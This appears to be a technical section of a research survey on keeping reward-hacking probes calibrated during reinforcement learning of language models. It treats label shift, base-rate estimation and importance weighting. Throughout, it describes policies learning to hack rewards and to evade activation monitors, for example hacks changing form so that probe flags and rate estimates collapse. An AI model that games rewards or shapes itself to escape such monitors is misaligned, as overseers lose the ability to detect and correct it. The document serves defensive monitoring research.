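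Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods leave out the KL penalty to allow larger changes in the policy. The formula then does not constrain p(h | y). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of the original model's correct answers. A small KL penalty favours the second policy, which is the limiting case of label shift. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), the gradient without the penalty depends only on whether a response is correct, not on how probability is spread among the correct responses. In practice, training tends to concentrate on solutions that were already common, so the correct answers given to a probe late in a run may be a narrow selection of those in its calibration set.

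*The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that the clipping in common algorithms keeps each update's KL divergence small even when the penalty is zero. It also cites work arguing that final policies stay fairly close to where they started. But a policy can stay close to π₀ overall and still change what the hacks look like, especially if hacks are rare.

The derivation also assumes that the map from text to activation is fixed, and how well this holds depends on how the trainers use the probe. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this by replaying their 553 labelled responses through models that they had trained against a monitor, after 360 and 720 steps and with three seeds. When the monitor had only lowered the reward, it still flagged nearly all the hacks, with few false alarms. When they had instead put the monitor's score directly into the loss, so that gradients flowed through the activations, it flagged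 none of the responses at step 720, across all four kinds of monitor and all three seeds. *Proactive Monitoring* thus supports the assumption for rewards, at least for ranking responses, and shows that it fails for direct penalties. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which also trains through the probe, likewise warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the behaviour persists.

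New kinds of hack are the hardest problem. The formula covers them in principle, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. Suppose the old policy would write a certain hack once in a million responses, the hack earns 1 point more than any other response, and τ = 0.05. The hack's odds grow by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million, so the new policy writes it in almost every response. A calibration set of a few thousand rollouts from the old policy would almost certainly not include it.

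Even familiar hacks are a mixture of types. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. If some types pass more often than others, training will favour them, and p(h | y = 1) will change with the mixture. Label shift is more plausible where only one kind of hack is available. The toy arithmetic run in *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* came close to this, because the model learned only to copy the planted answer and found no subtler hacks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) predicts that hacks will adapt to whatever evaluates them under sustained optimisation, which would make label shift less plausible.

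### Does the label cause the activation?

An older way to choose between the two assumptions, which needs no formula for the policy, is to ask whether the classifier predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) start from the idea that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If a classifier predicts an effect from its cause, a change in the inputs then gives no reason to expect a change in p(label | input), and covariate shift is the natural assumption. If it predicts a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction, label shift is natural. In their example of handwritten digits, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so if people start to write more sevens, the sevens should still look the same. *Causality for Machine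 Learning* (2019) reports that many classifiers turned out to be anticausal.

If a model's plan to cheat shapes its later activations, a hacking probe is anticausal too, and the rule suggests label shift. But the rule covers only changes to the cause, and reinforcement learning selects on reward. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge, following earlier work by Storkey, that selecting on a common effect of both variables can change the mechanism as well as the distribution of the cause. A reward that depends on both the label and the activation is such a common effect. Tasche's 2022 paper shows that selection produces covariate shift exactly when, among cases with the same features, the chance of selection does not depend on the label. A penalty on the probe's score meets that condition whether or not the plan to cheat caused the activation, so the reward, when known, is a better guide to the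 type of shift than the causal direction.

An activation may also contain information about both causes and effects of the label. The last token's activation, for example, can reflect both a loophole in the prompt, which makes hacking more likely, and the finished code, which results from the decision to hack. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies this mixed case and finds that covariate shift holds only if the change of setting does not act directly on the effects. Training that teaches the model to write its hacks differently would violate that condition.

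For a label such as "deceptive", whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label depends on how researchers assign it. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) make this point about labels for a writer's intent in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*. The intent causes the text if the writer states it before writing, but the text causes the label if other people annotate the text afterwards. Research on deception uses both kinds of label. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), another model reads the prompt and the response and judges whether the response is deceptive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false, so the label depends on something inside the model.

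The causal rule predicts covariate shift when the label comes from a judge or from a program that checks answers. This is compatible with the first case above, where rewarding correct answers produced a label shift, because the two results concern different inputs. The causal rule's input is the whole text, which determines the checker's verdict whatever the policy. In the first case the input is the probe's score, which reflects only part of the text. Among responses with the same score, training favours the correct ones, so a response with that score becomes more likely to be correct, even though each text keeps its label.

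Labels based on belief are less stable. The same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, and training may change what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) shows cases where even a prompt seems to have really changed a model's beliefs, so that an apparent lie might be better thought of as honest. This complicates the replay test, which assumes that old transcripts keep their labels. A program that overwrote its tests at step 0 is still a hack at step 300, but by then the model may have come to believe a statement it thought was false at step 0. *Telling FIBS* treats the choice of model as hardly mattering for well-known facts, which makes lies about such facts safer to replay. For other statements, a team would have to check what the current model believes before using the old labels to judge the probe.

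## Can label-shift correction recover a changed base rate?

If training changes how often the model hacks, but not what its hacks and honest programs look like, knowing the current base rate is enough to recalibrate the probe. Finding that rate is harder than using it, because nobody has labelled the new rollouts. The two main ways to estimate it from unlabelled data use either how many rollouts the probe flags or the scores themselves. Both work well under a true label shift but can fail badly once training has penalised the probe's score.

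### Multiplying by the ratio of prior odds

Let ρ₀ be the base rate in the calibration data and ρₜ the base rate at step t. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hack at activation h are

pₜ(1 | h) / pₜ(0 | h) = [pₜ(h | 1) / pₜ(h | 0)] · [ρₜ / (1 − ρₜ)].

Under label shift, the first factor on the right is the same as it was before training. Dividing the new odds by the old odds cancels it, which gives the correction:

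new odds = old odds × [ρₜ / (1 − ρₜ)] / [ρ₀ / (1 − ρ₀)].

The multiplier is the same for every rollout. In a logistic probe, the team adds its logarithm to b and leaves w alone.

Suppose hacking in the running example falls from 20% to 1%. The prior odds go from 1/4 to 1/99, so the multiplier is 4/99, or about 0.04, and b falls by 3.2. The correction lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.04 and a score of 0.90 to 0.27. The share of flags that are hacks falls from 82% to 15%.

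ρ₀ is easy to get wrong because it must be the base rate of the data used to calibrate the scores, which may not be the old policy's hack rate. A probe fitted on equal numbers of hacks and honest programs has ρ₀ = 0.5. If a team instead entered the old policy's hack rate of, say, 20%, the corrected odds would be four times too high on every rollout.

### Estimating the base rate by counting flags

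The flags on new rollouts come partly from hacks and partly from honest programs. If the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) have not changed, then

share flagged = TPR · ρₜ + FPR · (1 − ρₜ),

and solving for the base rate gives

ρₜ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

At a hack rate of 1%, the probe in the running example flags 9 hacks and 49.5 honest rollouts per 1,000 rollouts, or 5.85% of all rollouts. The formula returns (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, the correct rate.

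Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and usually call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed the version for any number of classes and named it black-box shift estimation. It starts from the confusion matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of calibration cases with predicted label i and true label j. Let μ be the distribution of predicted labels on the new data, and let wⱼ = pₜ(y = j) / p₀(y = j) be the factor by which class j has become more or less common. Under label shift,

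μ = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ.

In the running example, the rows of C are (0.18, 0.04) for flagged rollouts and (0.02, 0.76) for the rest, and μ is (0.0585, 0.9415). The solution is w = (0.05, 1.2375), so hacks are a twentieth as common as before and honest rollouts about 1.24 times as common.

The method assumes that the shift is a label shift, that every class in the new data also appears in the calibration data, and that C has an inverse, which for a probe means that the probe flags hacks and honest rollouts at different rates. It doesn't require calibrated scores, so a team can estimate the base rate even with a probe whose scores are meaningless as probabilities. Lipton and colleagues stress that the classifier can be biased or inaccurate, because the formula corrects for whatever error rates it has.

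### How precise is the estimate?

With 1,000 new rollouts, the standard error of the estimate in the running example is

√(0.0585 × 0.9415 / 1,000) / 0.85 ≈ 0.0087,

or about 0.9 percentage points. The quantity being estimated is 1%, so the team could hardly tell a policy that hacks in 1% of rollouts from one that never hacks.

Even this figure is optimistic, because it treats the probe's error rates as known exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers, and give a variance that includes the error from the calibration set. In the notation used here, with n new rollouts and a calibration set of m₁ hacks and m₀ honest rollouts, it is

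[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − ρₜ)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + ρₜ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where F is the share flagged. If the team measured its error rates on 200 hacks and 800 honest rollouts, the standard error rises to about 1.25 points. Collecting more unlabelled rollouts helps only up to a point. With an unlimited number, the standard error would still be 0.9 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the false positive rate. To bring that part down to 0.2 points, the team would need about 16,000 labelled honest rollouts.

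Lipton and colleagues also prove a general bound. With n labelled cases, m unlabelled ones and k classes, the squared error in w is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. If the classifier cannot tell two classes apart, σ is zero and the bound is infinite. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the share of the rarest class in the calibration data, which is a reason not to calibrate on a set with very few hacks. The theorem also requires n to exceed 80 log n / σ². In the running example, that works out at about 25,000 labelled rollouts.

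Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, remove this minimum. Their method estimates the amount of shift, w − 1, with a penalty on large values, and then applies only a fraction λ of it:

ŵ = 1 + λ · (estimated shift).

When data are scarce, λ is small and the correction is slight. This protects a classifier from extreme weights, but it biases an estimate of how common hacking is toward the old rate. With λ = 0.5 and an otherwise perfect estimate, a fall from 20% to 1% would look like a fall to 10.5%. A rise would also look too small, which is the more dangerous error for a monitor.

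### Using the scores instead of the flags

A flag records only which side of the threshold a score falls on. The other family of methods uses the whole score and looks for the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published the standard procedure in 2002, an example of expectation-maximisation (EM). For two classes it works like this:

1. Start with ρ = ρ₀.
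2. Correct every new rollout's score with the prior-odds formula, using the current ρ.
3. Average the corrected scores, take the result as the new ρ, and go back to step 2 until ρ stops changing.

Suppose the probe in the running example gives only two scores, 0.82 for flagged rollouts and 0.026 for all others, which match the old frequencies of hacking in the two groups. When hacking falls to 1%, the first pass lowers the estimate from 20% to 7.2%. The next three give 4.2%, 3.0% and 2.4%. The estimate is 1.3% after ten passes and eventually settles at 1.0%.

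The 7.2% from the first pass is simply the average of the uncorrected scores. (*RLSbench* (2023), which compares these estimators on benchmarks where label shift holds only roughly, uses that average as its baseline.)

EM climbs the log-likelihood, which for two classes is, up to a constant,

Σ log[ s · ρ/ρ₀ + (1 − s) · (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ₀) ],

with the sum running over the new rollouts' scores s. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that this function is concave. EM therefore cannot get stuck on a false peak, and any standard optimiser would find the same answer.

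The formula assumes that s is the true probability of a hack under the old distribution, so a miscalibrated probe can bias the estimated base rate. Suppose the probe's log-odds were already too high by 1 at calibration time. The two scores would then be 0.92 and 0.067. EM would estimate a hack rate of 29% instead of 20% on the old policy's rollouts, where nothing has shifted. After the true rate fell to 1%, it would estimate 6.2%. Counting flags would still give exactly 1%, provided the threshold flags the same rollouts as before.

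Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate the classifier on held-out data from the old distribution before they run EM. For a probe with raw score z, their preferred method amounts to Platt scaling, which replaces σ(z) with σ(αz + β) and chooses α and β to minimise the cross-entropy. Temperature scaling, a popular alternative, adjusts only α, and they found that without the offset β it left average scores systematically too high or too low for some classes.

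They also compute EM's ρ₀ by averaging the classifier's scores on the held-out data instead of counting labels, and they prove that EM then estimates no change when none has occurred. In the example with the offset, this would lower the post-fall estimate from 6.2% to 4.7%, which is an improvement but does not replace recalibration.

### Why the two methods are related

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that black-box shift estimation and maximum likelihood use the same approach with different amounts of information. Black-box shift estimation summarises each input by its predicted label, while maximum likelihood uses its score. Under label shift, the distribution of either summary on the new data is a mixture of its old distributions within each class. Both methods look for the mixing proportions that best reproduce the classifier's outputs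 on the new data.

This is why only maximum likelihood needs calibrated scores. When v is a flag, the confusion matrix supplies the probability of a hack given v, because the team has counted how many flagged and unflagged rollouts were hacks. The matrix therefore acts as a crude calibration with two bins. When v is the score s, maximum likelihood assumes that the probability of a hack given s is s, which is true only if the scores are calibrated. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth if the scores are calibrated and the classes remain distinguishable. If the scores are miscalibrated, their bound on the error has one term that shrinks as 1/√m with m unlabelled cases and another, proportional to the calibration error on the old data, that does not shrink as unlabelled cases are added.

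In return, the scores carry more information than flags do. A rollout that scores 0.99 is much stronger evidence of hacking than one just above the threshold, but counting flags treats them alike. Suppose the raw scores in the running example follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the threshold gives the usual 90% true-positive rate and 5% false-positive rate. With 1,000 rollouts and a hack rate of 1%, maximum likelihood would have a standard error of about 0.46 points, compared with 0.87 for counting flags. Garg and colleagues found experimentally that maximum likelihood had mean squared errors 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method. They attribute the gain to finer calibration, because maximum likelihood did no better than the confusion-matrix method when restricted to predicted labels.

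A team that doesn't trust its probe's calibration can get much of this gain by moving the threshold. On the same bell curves, a stricter threshold that catches 47% of hacks and flags only 0.13% of honest rollouts gives a standard error of 0.52 points. When hacks are rare, false alarms are the main source of noise, so the best threshold for estimating the hack rate can be much stricter than the best one for filtering.

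### What has to stay the same

Pure label shift requires p(h | y) to stay exactly the same, which is a strong assumption for a vector with thousands of entries. The estimators need only a weaker condition. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) define generalised label shift as the condition that some representation of the input, though not necessarily the input itself, keeps the same distribution within each class. They prove that w = C⁻¹ μ still holds for any classifier that uses only that representation.

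Label-shift correction can use the probe's score as the representation. Hacks at step 300 may then differ from the old hacks in variable names, prompts and activations, as long as the distribution of scores stays the same among hacks and among honest rollouts. Correction by counting flags requires only that the true and false positive rates stay fixed.

However, a penalty on the probe's score acts on the quantity that has to stay fixed. The table below gives the flag-counting formula's results for the pure label shift and for the two penalised cases of the running example from the previous section.

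| | Hacking falls to 1% | Penalty only | Penalty and extra reward for hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 5.85% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| True positive rate now | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| False positive rate now | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| *Estimated hack rate* | 1.0% | −4.3% | 2.3% |
| *Actual hack rate* | 1.0% | 3.7% | 21.9% |

With the penalty alone, the probe flags only 1.4% of rollouts. The formula still subtracts 5 percentage points for false alarms, although training has removed nearly all of them, so the estimated base rate is negative. With the extra reward for hacks, the probe flags 7% of rollouts. The formula again subtracts 5 points for false alarms, although almost all the flagged rollouts are hacks. It then divides the remaining 2 points by 0.85, which assumes that the probe still catches nine in ten hacks, but it now catches three in ten.

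Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this error when a team reuses error rates from one model on another. In the notation used here, it is

error = [ρₜ · (change in TPR) + (1 − ρₜ) · (change in FPR)] / (old TPR − old FPR).

With the penalty alone, the lost true positives lower the estimate by 2.5 points and the lost false positives lower it by 5.4. With the extra reward, they lower it by 15.2 and 4.4 points, respectively. The formula therefore underestimates how often the policy hacks once the policy has learned to avoid the probe.

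Correcting the scores with such an estimate makes them less accurate. In the last column, the estimated base rate of 2.3% gives a flagged rollout a probability of 30%, when the true figure is 97%, and an unflagged one 0.25%, when the true figure is 16%. The uncorrected probe's 82% and 2.6% were closer in both cases.

### An impossible answer is an alarm

If the probe's error rates have not changed, the share of rollouts it flags is a weighted average of 5% and 90%, so it must lie between them. No base rate can produce a share of 1.4%, so the team knows, without labelling any new rollouts, that something other than the base rate has changed.

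Small negative estimates do not prove this, since sampling noise can produce them. With the calibration set above and 1,000 new rollouts, a true label shift to a 1% hack rate gives a negative estimate about one time in five. But an estimate of −4.3% is 3.5 standard errors below zero, which is hard to attribute to chance.

A negative prevalence estimate is a warning sign, but standard software tends to hide it. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls a negative prevalence meaningless, and most methods avoid reporting one. Black-box shift estimation, as Alexandari and colleagues describe it, sets negative weights to zero. Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at 0 and 1, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues constrain the weights to be nonnegative when solving for w. Maximum likelihood estimates always stay between 0 and 1, so the only sign of trouble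 is an estimate stuck at either limit. Each of these methods would turn −4.3% into 0%, and the prior-odds formula would then assign every rollout a zero probability of being a hack. A team should log the raw value before the software truncates it.

The alarm can also miss a wrong estimate. Suppose the extra reward for hacks grows gradually from zero, with the penalty in place. As hacks become more common, the share of flags rises again. When it passes 5%, the estimate turns positive, but the true hack rate is already about 15%. From then on, the estimate looks like an ordinary low hack rate, and the team can't tell that it is wrong without labels or further assumptions.

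If the probe misses most hacks, an estimate near zero is weak evidence that hacks are rare, even without a penalty. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that judges conversations with transaction agents and catches only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one setting, the judge flagged nothing, which put no useful limit on the true defect rate. If it had flagged one case in ten, the true rate could have been anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its false positive rate. The paper offers these figures only as an illustration.

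### What happens when error rates differ between models

Fiedler used real answers to test whether error rates can be reused. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and a third model judged whether their reasoning was right. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct its verdicts on both models.

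On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the correction made the estimate of Gemma's accuracy much worse. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. The judge's raw verdicts gave an estimate of 69.9%, while the corrected estimate was 24.4%. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected comparison placed it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On mathematics questions, the judge's overall quality did not differ detectably between the models, yet the corrected results still showed a clear difference between two models that were practically tied.

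These errors may be larger than a probe's would be, because two checkpoints of one run are more alike than Gemma and Qwen. But the Countdown averages suggest that probes may have the same problem. The average score fell slightly while accuracy nearly doubled, so an estimator that assumed a fixed score distribution within each class would have shown a fall in accuracy.

### Following a base rate that keeps moving

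The base rate keeps changing during a run. A team could apply the estimator afresh at every training step, but each step has few rollouts. With 256 rollouts and a hack rate of 1%, the standard error from sampling is 1.7 percentage points. Pooling the last 16 steps reduces it to 0.4 points but makes the estimate lag behind changes in the rate. A jump in the hack rate from 1% to 50% would raise the share of rollouts flagged from 6% to almost 48% and show up within one step, whereas a slow drift from 1% to 2% would take many steps to detect.

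These figures also assume independent rollouts, but 16 rollouts come from each prompt. If the flags on two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as large, and the standard error doubles.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the choice between noise and lag. Its learner starts with labelled data and receives a small unlabelled batch each round. The learner estimates the current class shares with black-box shift estimation, uses them to reweight the losses on the original labelled data, and takes a gradient step on the classifier. The right step size depends on how fast the shares are changing, which is unknown in advance, so the method runs many copies with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have performed well.

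They measure success by dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with someone who knew the best classifier for every round. Over T rounds it grows at most in proportion to

V^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

where V is the total distance that the class shares travel. The average extra loss per round thus shrinks with the cube root of V/T: if the same total movement is spread over eight times as many rounds, the extra loss per round halves. Bai and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate in general, though theirs does better when the shares follow a pattern, such as a cycle. They also keep the negative estimates, because setting them to zero would bias the average over many batches.

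Later methods update the base-rate estimate in different ways. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) treats tracking the class shares as a regression problem and also achieves optimal dynamic regret without knowing the amount of drift. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) maintains a probability distribution over the shares instead of a single estimate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) adjusts the estimate after each sample. All of these methods assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. A penalty on the probe's score would break that assumption, so their base-rate estimates would be wrong.

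### Adding a few labels from the current policy

A small number of new labels can be used to measure the base rate instead of estimating it, while most of the calibration still relies on the old labels. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) first recalibrate on plentiful old data by sorting the scores into bins with equal numbers of scores and replacing each score with its bin's share of positives. They then count the classes in a small labelled sample from the new distribution and apply the prior-odds formula.

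In a simulation, the base rate fell from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones. The error measure was the mean squared gap between the recalibrated score and the true probability given the original score.

| Method | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate on old labels only | 0.019 |
| Recalibrate from scratch on new labels | 0.051 |
| Prior-odds correction only | 0.026 |
| Both steps combined | 0.0034 |

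Recalibrating from scratch with 100 new labels was worse than ignoring the shift, because that is enough labels for only a few coarse bins. The combined method used the new labels to estimate only one number. In general, the number of new labels it needs to reach a gap of ε grows as 1/ε, compared with ε^(−3/2) for recalibrating from scratch.

In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), recalibrating with estimated class weights worked almost as well as using the true ones. The old labels can also be used to check calibration. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) reweights old labelled cases to estimate how miscalibrated a classifier is on new data. This estimate assumes label shift, so it can't be used to detect when that assumption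 fails.

When hacks are rare, estimating even a single number, the new hack rate, takes many labels. If the rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 new rollouts contains no hacks 37% of the time, and the correction would then give every rollout a zero probability of being a hack. At that rate, the guarantee that Sun and colleagues prove would require almost 14,000 new labels for 90% confidence.

Still, at a 1% hack rate, labelling about 130 randomly chosen new rollouts gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, the same as running the probe on 1,000 unlabelled rollouts with perfectly known error rates. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. It takes the share flagged among all new rollouts and subtracts the amount by which the flagged share exceeds the hack share in the labelled ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*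 that, with labels from the current distribution, this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labels come from an older distribution, whereas Rogan–Gladen remains valid as long as the error rates hold. Rogan–Gladen loses that advantage when the policy is learning to avoid the probe. In the running example with a penalty and extra reward for hacks, about 28 of 130 newly labelled rollouts would be hacks, enough to show that the estimate of 2.3% was wrong.

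## Can importance weighting follow the policy as it moves?

Label-shift correction adds the same constant to every rollout's log-odds, so it can't correct for hacks that have started to look different. Importance weighting is more flexible because it weights each old labelled rollout separately, by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. Language models suit this method unusually well because they assign a probability to every response, so the weights can be exact. But exact weights become too noisy to use after a fairly small change in the policy.

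### Fitting on reweighted rollouts

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, set out the standard method. Suppose a team wants to know a probe's average loss on the current policy's rollouts but has labels only for old ones. For any loss ℓ,

E[ℓ(h, y)] under pₜ = E[w(h, y) · ℓ(h, y)] under p₀, where w(h, y) = pₜ(h, y) / p₀(h, y).

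The team multiplies each old rollout's loss by its weight and then fits the probe as usual. Under covariate shift, p(y | h) cancels from the ratio, so the weight becomes pₜ(h) / p₀(h), which the team can estimate without new labels.

Weighting is useful only if the probe is too simple to be right everywhere. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that a model of the correct form doesn't need it. Such a model learns the same p(y | h) wherever its examples come from, so weights only add noise. But a linear probe is rarely right at every activation. In the earlier example, rollouts scoring 0.3 were an even mix of two kinds, one with a 10% chance of being a hack and the other with a 50% chance. If training makes the second kind four times as common as the first, the weighted share of hacks is (0.1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 42%, and a weighted fit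 moves the score from 0.30 towards 0.42.

Validation should use the same importance weights as training. Ordinary cross-validation measures how well a probe does on old rollouts, so it can pick the wrong regularisation strength for new ones. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version of cross-validation that applies these weights to the held-out losses.

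### Estimating the weights from activations

Unlabelled activations from the current policy are very easy to collect. The team first replays the old transcripts through the current weights, so that the old and new activations come from the same model. It then needs the ratio pₜ(h) / p₀(h) at each old rollout.

Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make the old sample resemble the new one on average. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) explains the procedure. Let φ(h) be a long list of features computed from h, rich enough that two distributions with the same average φ must be identical. The method chooses non-negative weights to minimise

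‖ (1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(hᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(h′ⱼ) ‖²,

where the hᵢ are the n old activations and the h′ⱼ are the m new ones. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, instead fit a model of the ratio itself, which avoids the harder problem of estimating each density separately.

The simplest way to estimate the ratio is to train a second classifier to tell new activations from old ones. If the two samples are the same size, the classifier's odds that an activation is new are the estimate. If the sizes differ, the odds are off by a constant factor. *JAWS* (2022) notes that this factor disappears when the weights are normalised.

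All of these methods need the two samples to overlap. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at m and −m. A classifier learns the ratio from points that fall on the other curve's side, which only about one in 740 do when m = 3. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers typically estimate ratios well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and are often severely wrong when it is much larger. An exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly. In *KMM-CP*'s (2026) synthetic experiment, a classifier gave enormous weights to a few poorly covered points, while kernel mean matching kept the weights bounded but still tried to correct regions where it had no data.

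Activations make this harder because they have so many dimensions. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 3,000 rollouts, a linear classifier can almost always separate old from new perfectly, even if both samples come from the same distribution. Without strong regularisation, every estimated ratio would be zero or infinite. Reducing each activation to the probe's score solves that problem, but the weights then can't correct the probe's calibration. All rollouts with a score of 0.3 would get the same weight, so the share of hacks among them would stay the same.

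Even perfect activation weights are correct only under covariate shift. In the running example, suppose that hacking falls from 20% to 2% by a pure label shift, and that the only information in the activation is whether the probe flags the rollout. The flagged share drops from 22% to 6.7%, and the weights match that drop but leave the share of hacks within each group at its old value, 82% for flagged rollouts and 2.6% for the rest. The reweighted data would then have a hack rate of 7.9%, about four times the true rate.

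### Using the policy's own probabilities

A team training a language model can avoid that assumption by weighting whole responses. The weight of response u to prompt x is

w(x, u) = πₜ(u | x) / π₀(u | x),

and its logarithm is a sum over the tokens of the response, with each token contributing the difference between its log-probabilities under the two policies. If the team saved the old log-probabilities when it sampled the rollouts, one pass through the current model supplies the rest. The same pass produces the replayed activations, so the weights cost nothing extra.

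The joint probability of a prompt, response and label is p(x) · π(u | x) · p(y | x, u). If the prompts come from the same pool and the response determines the label, as it does when a program checks the answer, then only π(u | x) changes, and the importance weight is the ratio of the current policy's probability of the response to the old policy's. The activation is a function of the prompt and response, so it requires no further assumption. The weighted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the probe's loss on current rollouts, whether the shift in activations is a label shift, a covariate shift or a mixture.

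In the hardest case of the running example, both standard corrections failed because the policy earned an extra 2τ for every hack and lost 3τ for every flagged rollout.

| | Old count | Weight | Reweighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, flagged | 180 | 0.38 | 68 |
| Hack, not flagged | 20 | 7.6 | 151 |
| Honest, flagged | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Honest, not flagged | 760 | 1.02 | 779 |

The last column is exactly what the new policy produces. The team learns, without labelling any new rollouts, that 97% of flagged rollouts and 16% of unflagged ones are now hacks. It doesn't need to know the size of the reward for hacking or even what the reward was.

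Importance weighting requires that the old policy could have written everything the new one writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that language models meet this condition because their output layer gives every token a positive probability. But many teams sample only from the most probable tokens at each step, which sets the probability of the rest to zero, so the condition can fail. The weights must also use the probabilities the team actually sampled from, including the effect of any temperature setting. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, note that the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even when the model is the same. These errors can add up over hundreds of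 tokens.

Importance weighting can also fail when the old policy's probability of an output is positive but very small. The earlier one-in-a-million hack, which the new policy writes almost every time, has a weight of about a million. If a calibration set of 5,000 old rollouts contains no copy of the hack, its estimated rate is zero. In the 0.5% of sets with one copy, the estimate is 1,000,000 / 5,000, or 20,000%. The estimate is unbiased because these results average out to the correct 100%, but no single calibration set gives a useful answer.

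### How many rollouts the weights leave

The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n when all n weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single rollout has nearly all the weight. As Huang and colleagues explain, a weighted average of n rollouts is, under mild conditions, about as noisy as an ordinary average of ESS fresh ones. In the table above, 1,000 old rollouts have an effective sample size of 508, which is quite good. But in that example, the policy changed only how often it produced each of four kinds of rollout. A real policy also changes its wording, and every such change affects the weights.

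A simple model shows how quickly the effective sample size falls. The log-weight is a sum of many small contributions from tokens, so suppose that it follows a normal distribution with variance v over the old policy's rollouts. The weights must average 1, which forces the mean log-weight to be −v/2. Over the new policy's rollouts the mean is +v/2, and that mean is by definition the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. So v = 2 · KL. The average squared weight is exp(v), which gives

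ESS / n ≈ exp(−2 · KL).

| KL for the whole response | Response length at 0.01 nats per token | What 10,000 old rollouts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 10 tokens | 8,187 |
| 1 nat | 100 tokens | 1,353 |
| 2 nats | 200 tokens | 183 |
| 3 nats | 300 tokens | 25 |
| 5 nats | 500 tokens | 0.45 |

The middle column follows from KL divergence adding up over tokens. An average change of 0.01 nats per token is barely visible, but it adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response. At 5 nats, 10,000 labelled rollouts are worth less than one fresh rollout. To stay at 1 nat over 500 tokens, the policy could move by only 0.002 nats per token.

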